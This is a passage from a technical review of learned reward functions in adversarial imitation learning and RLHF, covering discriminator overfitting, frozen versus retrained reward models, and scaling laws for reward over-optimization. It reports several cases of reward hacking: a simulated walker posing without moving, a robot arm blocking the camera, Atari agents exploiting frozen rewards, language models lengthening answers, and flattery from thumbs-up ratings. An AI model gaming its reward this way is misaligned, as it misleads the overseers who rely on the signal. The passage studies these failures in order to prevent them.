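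Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. Ordinary GAIL failed on all four of their main tasks, even though nobody had deliberately introduced irrelevant differences between the demonstrations and the policy's episodes. An improved version of GAIL could solve a block-lifting task, but it failed when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks, because its discriminator had memorized where the blocks stood at the start of all 100 demonstrations. When the researchers started the policy's episodes from those positions, the policy did much better.

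To confirm the diagnosis, they collected 25 more demonstrations that were not used to train the discriminator. Its output for the training demonstrations rose towards 1, while its output for the new ones fell below 0.5. It classified competent human behaviour as the policy's because it had not been trained on those particular recordings. This test does not require knowing the true reward.

Their remedy, TRAIL, needs expert and policy examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. It uses the first 10 frames of each episode, when neither the expert nor the policy has done much. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on them, which makes it unlearn whatever it was using to tell them apart. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four main tasks. Training on the true reward solved only one, because that reward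 was zero until the robot succeeded.

TRAIL also depended on randomly distorting the images during training. On the task with extra blocks, it scored about 180 out of 200 with distortions and about 10 without. The improved version of GAIL scored about 30 with distortions and about 5 without. The early frames must also contain the irrelevant difference and nothing about the task, which the designer has to judge.

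*SeMAIL* (2023) reports the same fault in a running task where the expert and the policy had different video backgrounds. An earlier method's discriminator gave the policy almost no positive signal. *SeMAIL* separates the running body from the background, and its discriminator's output stayed close to 0.5.

### Limiting what the discriminator can use

Another approach is to give the discriminator less information. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, add an encoder that turns each input x into a noisy code z, and the discriminator sees only the code. The encoder E(z | x) has to satisfy

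average of KL(E(z | x) ‖ r(z)) ≤ I_c,

where r is a fixed normal distribution. The left-hand side is an upper bound on how much information z carries about x. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit, so a low enough limit prevents the discriminator from being perfect. The policy's behaviour and the expert's then overlap in the code, and small improvements by the policy can change its reward. The algorithm strengthens the penalty whenever the average exceeds I_c and relaxes it otherwise.

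Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy acrobatic moves, each from a single motion-capture clip. The table gives the humanoid's average joint-angle error in radians. A gradient penalty discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output when its input changes slightly.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.01 | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
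| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with noisy inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| GAIL with bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| GAIL with both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck helped most on the difficult moves, and with the gradient penalty it performed nearly as well as a reward that experts designed by hand. When the demonstration was a video, GAIL did not learn to run, but the version with the bottleneck did. The discriminator with the bottleneck responded mainly to the area of the image around the character, while GAIL's responses were less structured.

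Peng and colleagues also used AIRL to learn a reward in a maze with two internal walls, then trained a new policy on that reward in the maze's mirror image. The new policy scored −0.2 with the reward from plain AIRL, 74.0 when AIRL had the bottleneck, and 156.5 when it had both the bottleneck and the gradient penalty. An expert scored 153.2. This suggests that a smoother reward is easier to reuse. But a version that kept the noisy encoder and dropped the information limit scored 62.3, and results varied so much between runs that the limit's own contribution in this maze is unclear.

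A bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator uses, but not which information. If the expert's gripper is dark and the policy's is light, the discriminator can tell them apart by colour alone, which takes very little information to encode. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong regularization (any general constraint that keeps a model simple) could make such a case worse. An image-based discriminator also has to locate the block that matters, so no general limit can stop it from locating the other blocks. Bottlenecks and similar constraints work better against a discriminator that memorizes many small details than against one that relies on a single consistent difference.

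### Policy data as unlabelled data

A discriminator that relies on lighting gives an uninformative reward because the policy cannot change the lighting. If the policy can control the irrelevant feature, it can exploit the reward, as when a language model learns to write longer answers because they score higher. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) studied rewards that are too low and rewards that are too high in the same experiments, and proposed a single remedy for both.

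GAIL treats all the policy's data as negative examples, which is reasonable while the policy behaves at random. But a good policy sometimes succeeds, and GAIL still labels those successes as negative. The discriminator can then reduce its loss only by finding some irrelevant difference between the policy's successes and the expert's. If the aim is to complete the task, the expert's data are examples of success, while the policy's data are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

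A classifier can learn from such data if someone supplies η, the share of successes in the mixture. The average loss over the policy's data is η times the loss on its successes plus (1 − η) times the loss on its failures. If the policy's successes look like the expert's, the demonstrations can stand in for them, and subtraction leaves the failures:

(1 − η) · (loss on failures) = E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)].

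With D high for success, the discriminator minimizes

η · E_expert[−log D] + max(−δ, E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)]),

where δ is a small tolerance. The maximum is there because a real loss on failures cannot be negative, but the estimate can be. Suppose η is 0.5 and the discriminator has memorized the demonstrations, giving them D = 0.99 and all the policy's data D = 0.01. The estimated loss on failures is then 0.01 − 0.5 × 4.61, or about −2.3. An impossible value like this is a sign of overfitting, and when the estimate falls below −δ, the algorithm reverses the update that produced it.

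Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, a two-legged walker had to move forward. In the other two, a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack a red cube on a blue one. The discriminators received only camera images, while the policies received the exact state, so any errors in perceiving the scene came from the reward. Xu and Denil used 50 expert demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking.

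All the imitation methods learned to walk nearly as well as the expert. On lifting, GAIL without image distortions overfitted from the start and learned nothing. With distortions it learned, but the new method learned faster and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps, and the new method did far better, though it fell short of the expert.

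During training on the lifting task, the researchers also tracked the discriminators' outputs on held-out demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator classified the training demonstrations correctly throughout, but its score for the held-out ones fell as the policy improved. The new discriminator kept classifying both sets as successes. Both discriminators recognized held-out failures, so a test on failures alone would have missed GAIL's problem.

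### A frozen reward that the policy fooled

In the other half of the paper, Xu and Denil fitted a reward model to states labelled with the true reward and froze it. The labels were accurate, and the states came from a policy at every stage of learning, from random movement to expert performance. Policies trained on this reward still found ways to fool it:

- The walker stood in a walking pose without moving, and the model gave it a high reward.
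- The arm dropped the object it was meant to lift, but the gripper was outside the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high.
- In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

Training several reward models and using their lowest prediction as the reward gave only temporary protection. On the walking task, this ensemble did better at first, but performance then declined because none of the models was reliable on the new behaviour.

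As a remedy, Xu and Denil keep the reward model frozen and train a discriminator alongside it to recognize states where the reward model's predictions are reliable. The discriminator's positive examples are the labelled states, and its unlabelled examples are the policy's latest states. The policy receives the predicted reward where the discriminator's output D is above 0.5 and zero elsewhere. This method did about as well as training on the true reward on lifting, and it reached the best performance on stacking. The reward dropped to zero as soon as the gripper left the camera's view.

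They also tried a discriminator that treated all the policy's states as negative examples, as GAIL does. On lifting, policies trained this way did about as badly as those trained on the frozen reward alone. This version failed because it greatly underestimated the true reward, whereas the frozen reward model had greatly overestimated it.

Frozen rewards tend to be too high because training moves the policy toward states that the model overrates, and nothing corrects the model there. This happened with frozen reward models in Atari games. A co-trained discriminator's rewards tend to be too low because each update labels the policy's latest behavior as non-expert, including the parts it got right. Updating a reward during training therefore does not guarantee that it improves. When raters compare the policy's new responses, their labels depend on how good the responses are, whereas a discriminator's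 labels depend only on where the data came from.

Even with good labels, a reward model may keep underrating good states. Freire and colleagues describe this problem in the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, which keeps collecting comparisons during training. If the reward model gives a low score to a good but unfamiliar state, the policy learns to avoid that state, so raters never see it. Overrating is different because the policy seeks out overrated states and so produces data that could expose the error. When Freire and colleagues replaced 10% of the actions with random ones while collecting behaviour for comparison, the method became more stable and did better on a task that was hard to explore.

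The main weakness of Xu and Denil's remedy is that it depends on η. The discriminator classifies everything as failure if η is too low and everything as success if η is too high. The right value should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and chose it by search. A value of 0.5 worked best on lifting in both halves of the study. Finding it required comparing policies by the true reward, which would be unavailable in most real uses of imitation learning.

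A recent method suggests that a frozen reward can work if it is designed to be zero where there are no data. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a policy π by behaviour cloning and use α(log π(a | s) − log p(a | s)) as a fixed reward, where p is uniform over actions. This is the log-policy reward that Cao and colleagues analysed, shifted by a constant. In unfamiliar states, the network's predictions return to the uniform distribution, so the reward is zero.

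They used this reward to fine-tune pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model, on six simulated tasks, and reached success rates of at least 90% on five. The method also penalizes the policy for moving away from the cloned policy and averages its actions with those of pi-0.5, so it has little freedom to find errors in the reward.

### The ablation study of 2021

By 2021 researchers had proposed so many fixes that it was unclear which ones mattered. Orsini and colleagues built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices that could reproduce most of the variants, and used it for half a million training runs on ten simulated control tasks. They drew the settings at random instead of changing one at a time, because the best value of one choice often depended on another. They scored each policy by its average true return over the whole of training, so fast learning counted as well as the final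 result.

The study confirmed that the absorbing state matters. On the five tasks where better behaviour makes episodes longer, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the other rewards when the absorbing state was left out, but lost that advantage when it was included. Orsini and colleagues concluded that the sign of the reward, more than imitation, had driven much of the learning.

Regularization mattered less than earlier papers had suggested. On the four easiest tasks, the best settings gave excellent results, and regularization added little or nothing. It helped on harder tasks, where spectral normalization, which limits how sharply each layer of the discriminator can respond to its input, did best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training. Without regularization inside the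 network, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which gives it less chance to memorize the demonstrations.

These rankings may not hold on other tasks. Chirra and colleagues took their regularization settings from this study and trained GAIL on three small arcade games, where a score of 1 matches the expert. GAIL averaged 0.85 without regularization and 0.32 with spectral normalization.

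Replay had a clearer benefit. Kostrikov and colleagues trained both the policy and the discriminator on stored experience from earlier in training, which cut the interaction needed by a factor of 10 on average. In theory, discriminator training should reweight old data to represent the current policy, but it worked well in their experiments without this correction. Orsini and colleagues found that the discriminator did best when the replay buffer held as much of the policy's past behaviour as possible. This fits the evidence from AIRL and DARL that a reward trained only on recent behaviour becomes unreliable on earlier behaviour, although Orsini and colleagues did not test whether new policies could learn from their final discriminators.

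Starting from a policy trained by behaviour cloning helped little. The policy usually got worse as soon as adversarial training began, because the discriminator and the network that predicts future rewards started with random weights. RLHF avoids part of this problem because developers train the reward model before they optimize the language model on it.

Most imitation research had used demonstrations from other trained policies, as Ho and Ermon did in 2016. Orsini and colleagues compared such synthetic demonstrations with human ones on two tasks for a simulated hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, and several conclusions changed:

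| Choice | Synthetic demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | Usually better with actions included | Better without actions |
| Regularization | Less important | More important |
| Discriminator | Larger network, faster learning | Smaller network, slower learning |

Xu and Denil's loss also did better than spectral normalization on both tasks with human demonstrations, although it was not among the best methods on the other tasks. One possible reason is that a policy may be unable to match human data exactly. People sometimes paused before acting, and they stopped when they thought they had finished, while the policy always had to act for 200 steps. The discriminator could use these differences to tell people from the policy, however well the policy did the task.

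Orsini and colleagues also suggest a reason for the change in the best reward. GAIL's reward minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit, so the penalty for an unavoidable mismatch is limited too. AIRL's reward minimizes a KL divergence that can become infinite if the policy visits even one state the expert never visits. This explanation is tentative, because the evidence covers only two tasks and some of the hammering demonstrations may have been failures. Still, the comparison is a reason to be careful about applying the older results to RLHF, because most of them came from synthetic experts, while RLHF data often come from people.

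## From 2017: preference reward models, frozen or retrained

In 2017 researchers trained preference reward models much like discriminators, updating the learned reward as the policy changed. Developers of language models later tended to freeze the reward model instead. Experiments on video games and simulated robots show how freezing it can go wrong.

### Comparing clips while the policy learns

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at once. The policy acts and learns from the predicted reward. A program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and sends them to a person, who chooses the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The third process keeps refitting the reward model, a neural network that scores each step, to all the comparisons so far. The Bradley–Terry formula applies to whole clips, and a clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores.

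Christiano and colleagues took several steps to guard against errors in the reward. They averaged three networks, each fitted to a different resample of the comparisons, and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most, though on some tasks choosing clips this way did worse than choosing at random. They assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. They also prevented episodes from ending early, because an early end can reveal part of the task, as it did on Hopper.

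With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, but the agent made substantial progress on most. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

Gathering all the comparisons at the start of training led to poor results, including the Pong failure, so Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout.

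Control researchers have largely followed that advice. *Preference VLM* (2025) describes alternating updates of reward and policy as the usual procedure. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model makes the comparisons, and the program rescores all stored experience after every reward update. For language models, by contrast, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a standard pipeline in which developers finish the reward model before starting reinforcement learning.

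### GAIL, AIRL and RLHF side by side

| | GAIL | AIRL | RLHF reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Demonstrations and the policy's behaviour | Demonstrations and the policy's behaviour | Comparisons by people or a program |
| Loss | Logistic, on single steps | Logistic, on single steps, with the policy's probability inside the discriminator | Logistic, on the difference between two scores |
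| Where the worse examples come from | The current policy | The current policy and its recent versions | The rejected half of each pair, often from the starting model |
| Updated during training? | Yes | Yes | Usually in control, seldom for language models |
| Value at the optimum | D = 0.5 wherever the expert goes | f = log-probability of the expert's action; under strict conditions, g = the true reward plus a constant | The raters' score plus a constant for each prompt, where comparisons cover the responses |
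| What holds the policy back | Discriminator updates and a limit on each policy step | Discriminator updates and an entropy bonus | New comparisons, if anyone collects them; a KL penalty for language models |
| Meant for reuse? | No | Yes, but only g | Yes, since a frozen model must score later versions of the policy |

GAIL, AIRL and preference reward models all use the logistic function σ in their losses. GAIL trains a discriminator with logit ℓ to minimize −log σ(ℓ) on the expert's behaviour and −log σ(−ℓ) on the policy's. AIRL uses the same loss with ℓ = f − log π. A preference reward model minimizes −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows that GAIL's loss also works on whole responses from a language model.

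The link becomes closer if demonstrations always count as winners and the policy's samples as losers. Let p(y) be the demonstrator's probability of producing y, and q(y) the policy's. A pair in which a beats b then occurs with frequency p(a)q(b), and one in which b beats a with frequency p(b)q(a). The Bradley–Terry model fits best when exp(r(a) − r(b)) equals the ratio of these frequencies, so

r(y) = log(p(y) / q(y)) + constant.

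This is the logit of GAIL's best discriminator, apart from the constant. A reward model trained this way would therefore go out of date as q changed, unlike one fitted to a person's choices between responses from the same model.

### Does RLHF imitate the preferred responses?

A more ambitious claim is that RLHF is itself a form of imitation, with the preferred responses as the demonstrations. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*. They start from the policy that RLHF would ideally reach with β = 1, which is π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x). Suppose we choose r so that this policy imitates the preferred responses, using the same loss as behaviour cloning. For each preferred response y₁, the loss is, up to a constant,

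−r(x, y₁) + log Σ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)),

where the sum covers every possible response y. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace π₀ inside it with a distribution that gives half its weight to the preferred response y₁ and half to the rejected response y₂. The loss becomes −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) minus log 2, which is the ordinary reward model loss. On this reading, fitting the reward model clones the preferred responses, and reinforcement learning then transfers the result to a model that can generate text.

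The formal result is derived with β = 1, assuming the fitted model can match the distribution of preferred responses. If so, supervised training on the preferred responses should reach the same policy as RLHF. Xiao and colleagues say this would take full data coverage and unlimited computation. In practice, supervised training spreads probability over everything in the data, while RLHF concentrates it on responses with high rewards.

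Replacing π₀ matters even in a tiny example. Suppose the reference model produces responses a and b 50% of the time each, and raters prefer a 73% of the time. Response a is then preferred in 62% of randomly drawn pairs (the 25% where both responses are a, plus 73% of the half where they differ), so a perfect imitator would produce response a 62% of the time. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model would produce it 73% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99% with β = 0.2. More generally, RLHF can make a response more than twice as likely as it is under the reference model, but a perfect imitator can't, because a response has only two chances to appear in each pair.

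The replacement also removes a safeguard. In the earlier example with three responses, nobody had compared c with anything, and the network gave it a score of 4. The exact sum includes c, so raising its score from 0 to 4 would increase the imitation loss by about 0.25. The pairwise loss includes only a and b, so it doesn't change. In guided cost learning and GAIL, the reward for c would fall once the policy began producing it, but a frozen reward model would keep giving it a 4.

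The paper's training curves also count against reading the claim literally. Xiao and colleagues derive direct preference optimization (DPO) as a special case of imitating the preferred responses. Yet when they trained a Mistral model with DPO, the probability it assigned to the preferred responses kept falling. Their own method, which fits probability ratios without the Bradley–Terry assumption, also lowered this probability, but by less.

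### Demonstrations and comparisons in nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to the 2017 method. The nine games included Pong, Breakout and three that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agent first copied a human player's demonstrations, then trained for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. After each round, the reward model learned from new comparisons. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most runs a program with access to the game's score made the comparisons, and the researchers blacked out the on-screen score so the reward model could not read it.

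In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues also generated comparisons from the demonstrations. They paired each clip chosen from the agent's first episodes with a random demonstration clip and labelled the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500 without more work for the judge. They describe the step as closely related to GAIL, but GAIL keeps adding the policy's latest behaviour to the worse examples, whereas these labels used only the agent's first episodes. The labels therefore never marked down good play later in training simply because the agent produced it. Xu and Denil found that this does happen when all of a policy's data is treated as negative examples.

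The combined method beat pure imitation in seven games and the human player in two, Pong and Enduro. The automatic labels helped in the three games that are hard to explore. They hurt in Breakout, where the human player had never used the winning trick of sending the ball behind the wall. The table gives approximate average scores for the hard games, and its second column shows the scores with automatic labels.

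| Game | Demonstrations and learned reward | Demonstrations and true reward | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,200 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,400 |

### What happened when the reward was frozen

For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any game, although its job should have been easier because the frozen model had already learned from every comparison in that run. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed.

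The researchers point to several weaknesses in the reward models. In games with few scoring events, most pairs of clips contain no points, so the comparisons are ties and the model learns little from them. A judge who always picks the higher score gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100, so the model has trouble learning how much each event is worth. The predicted rewards also matched the true ones less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and an agent can exploit such errors in timing. For example, if a model gives its reward just before the agent picks up an object, the agent may earn more by approaching the object repeatedly than by taking it.

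The first agent trained for only 100,000 steps on each version of the reward. If it found an exploit, the behaviour soon appeared in the clips sent for comparison, and the next version could correct the error. The new agent trained on a frozen reward for 50 million steps, 500 times as long. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards. When feedback continued, they saw scores drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

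Continued feedback did not help when the raters' judgements were wrong, because more comparisons from the same raters would only have reinforced the resulting behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, human raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive.

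Retraining can also fail to change the reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained first on demonstrations and then on comparisons. At the switch, its gradients fell almost to zero and it stopped learning. The paper proposes keeping the first reward fixed and learning a correction to add to it.

### The relearning test

Ibarz and colleagues gave the frozen-reward experiment about half a page. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on the same test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the reward model, trained a new, randomly initialized policy on it, and scored both policies on the true reward.

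Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Every run collected 2,000 simulated comparisons over 50 rounds, and the researchers varied only how long the first policy trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps (1 million to 8 million in total). For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training raised the first policy's return but lowered the new policies' returns, so ranking the rewards by the first policy's return would have put them in the wrong order.

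McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of behaviour in the comparisons was the cause. With 8 million steps, the first policy improved so much between rounds that nearly all the clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million the clips ranged from poor to good. A reward model fitted mostly to good running may give little useful guidance to a policy just starting to train. Luo and colleagues similarly found that GAIL discriminators saved late in training scored poor behaviour above good. However, McKinney and colleagues did not vary the mix of clips while holding the amount of training fixed, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

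The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 gridworld. There, longer training moved the learned reward further from the true one, by a measure that ignores scale and potential shaping, but the new policies did no worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple environment the first policy either finds the best behaviour or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

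A second gridworld shows more clearly how a new policy can go wrong. It has an inside room and an outside room, joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The first policy spent most of its time inside, so few comparisons covered the outside, and the reward networks sometimes gave squares there very high scores by mistake. Some new policies did substantially better than the first, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns close to zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, the first policy's performance barely changed, and every new policy did at least as well as the first. Averaging lowers falsely high scores if the networks make different mistakes. It would not help with an error that all five shared, and Xu and Denil's ensemble eventually failed on their walking robot.

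A low true return after relearning can therefore have two causes. The new policy may have found behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly, as in the Atari games, or the learned reward may have given the policy too little guidance to learn anything. Comparing the predicted reward with the true reward shows which cause applies, because the predicted reward rises only in the first case.

### Rewards that work for the wrong reason

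A reward can pass the relearning test and still misrepresent the task. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward networks on an expert's behaviour, using the true reward as the label. These labels were more informative than comparisons, so any faults were not due to poor feedback.

In one gridworld, the agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The researchers measured how sensitive the reward network was to each pixel, which led them to suspect that it gave a point whenever no goal block was visible. They tested this with artificial images and found that the output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal. The output was close to 0 when the agent covered one goal and a second remained visible, although the correct reward was 1.

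Even so, policies trained on the wrong rule performed well, including in a new environment with two goals. Covering either goal left fewer goal blocks visible, so it still earned more reward than anything else the agent could do. Michaud and colleagues point out, without testing it, that the rule would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed every goal, because the agent would go to that object.

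In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network relied on the score display. The researchers removed the display and trained new policies on the same network. Their average return was 540, compared with 934 for policies trained on the true reward without the display. With the display visible, the averages were 712 and 1,746. Removing the display made the learned reward much noisier, but relative to the true reward it was no worse for training. Knowing which features a network uses can therefore reveal a risk, but not whether a policy trained on it will fail.

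### Repaired rewards and longer training

The most encouraging results for frozen rewards come from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). The method starts with a flawed, human-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. Each round trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which need not be good. As in GAIL, one side of each comparison comes from the latest policy, but here the label depends on which behaviour is better. The training loss favours lowering the reward for bad behaviour over raising it for good behaviour, and discourages changes where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly.

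They then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies in simulations of road traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment for diabetes. The new policies were near-optimal in all three. When the researchers trained them for longer than the policies used during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies used to repair the reward. That is sensible, but a reward that passes a relearning test of one length can still fail a longer one. These tests used simulated comparisons and three random seeds.

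### A good policy without a good reward

Joint training can produce a good policy from a reward that is never right everywhere. At each stage, the reward only has to steer the current policy towards better behaviour, and the next comparisons can correct it before the policy has changed much. In the extreme case of GAIL, the reward eventually becomes constant on the expert's behaviour while the policy remains good. A preference reward should keep more information, but its errors have still been corrected only on behaviour that one policy produced. A new policy that starts elsewhere, explores differently or trains for longer may find errors that the first one never encountered. McKinney and colleagues even argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy has learned a policy and not a reward.

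Frozen rewards do not always fail. Six of the nine Atari games showed no comparable collapse, and two of the three repaired rewards held up under longer training. The evidence also comes from outside imitation learning. Finn and colleagues compared frozen and updated rewards on a robot in 2016, and a year later Christiano and colleagues found the problem with frozen rewards in their own preference method.

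The failures may not carry over equally to language models. The explanation for HalfCheetah involves a reward that cannot guide an unskilled policy, but RLHF starts with a language model that is already skilled. The Atari explanation requires only that the policy reach behaviour the reward overrates and keep training on it. A language model could do that too, although a KL penalty makes it harder.

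## From 2020: over-optimization of reward models for language models

Language models trained on a fixed reward model also tend to improve for a while and then get worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons in which paid labellers chose the better of two summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

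The researchers then deliberately over-optimized against an earlier version of the reward model. They trained policies with different KL penalties and had labellers compare the results with the human-written summaries. Policies that stayed close to the starting model improved, but those that moved further away produced summaries that labellers liked less, even though their predicted scores were higher. Eventually labellers tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

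The same paper may help explain why developers of language models moved away from updating the reward throughout training. An earlier project had collected comparisons while the policy trained, and its labellers gave high marks to summaries that its researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent labellers large batches of comparisons, trained them closely, and after each batch refitted the reward model to all the data collected so far. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

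### A gold reward in place of people

Collecting enough human judgements to measure the rise and fall in detail would be too expensive for most researchers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized against the small models and scored the results with the gold model.

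They optimized the learned reward with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning using PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The KL divergence of the kept responses from the policy's ordinary responses is about log n − (n − 1)/n nats (using the natural logarithm), which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

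Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the improvement in the gold score. The curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the improvement diminishes. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. But they settled on the first after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

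The following example for reinforcement learning uses made-up constants, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. It also assumes that the learned reward grows as 0.7d, because Gao and colleagues found that it eventually rises roughly in proportion to d.

| KL divergence | d | Learned reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.14 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 1.48 |
| 144 | 12 | 8.4 | 1.24 |
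| 256 | 16 | 11.2 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 20 | 14.0 | 0.02 |
| 625 | 25 | 17.5 | −1.09 |

The slope of the gold score is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), or 7.4 here. By a KL divergence of 400, the policy has lost almost all of its gain in gold score, and after that it scores lower than when it started. A developer who could see only the learned reward would see no sign of trouble at any point.

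### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α in reinforcement learning stayed nearly the same. Small changes in β have large effects. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the best gold score from 1.5 to 3.0 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to about 400.

More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

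The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher learned reward at a given distance from the starting model, but not a higher gold score, so it affected the gold score like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, much as TRPO does in GAIL. That limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues did not know why.

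Independent noise in the learned reward would not make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the link between the two scores weakens. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose learned reward is 2 points above average then has a gold score that is, on average, 1 point above average. Choosing responses with higher learned rewards would keep raising the gold score on average, but by only half as much as the learned reward.

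Because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition, the experiment also can't detect labels that misrepresent what people want, such as the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI blamed for GPT-4o's flattery.

### The same curve in later work

Over-optimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons, and uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

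Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with newer models. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

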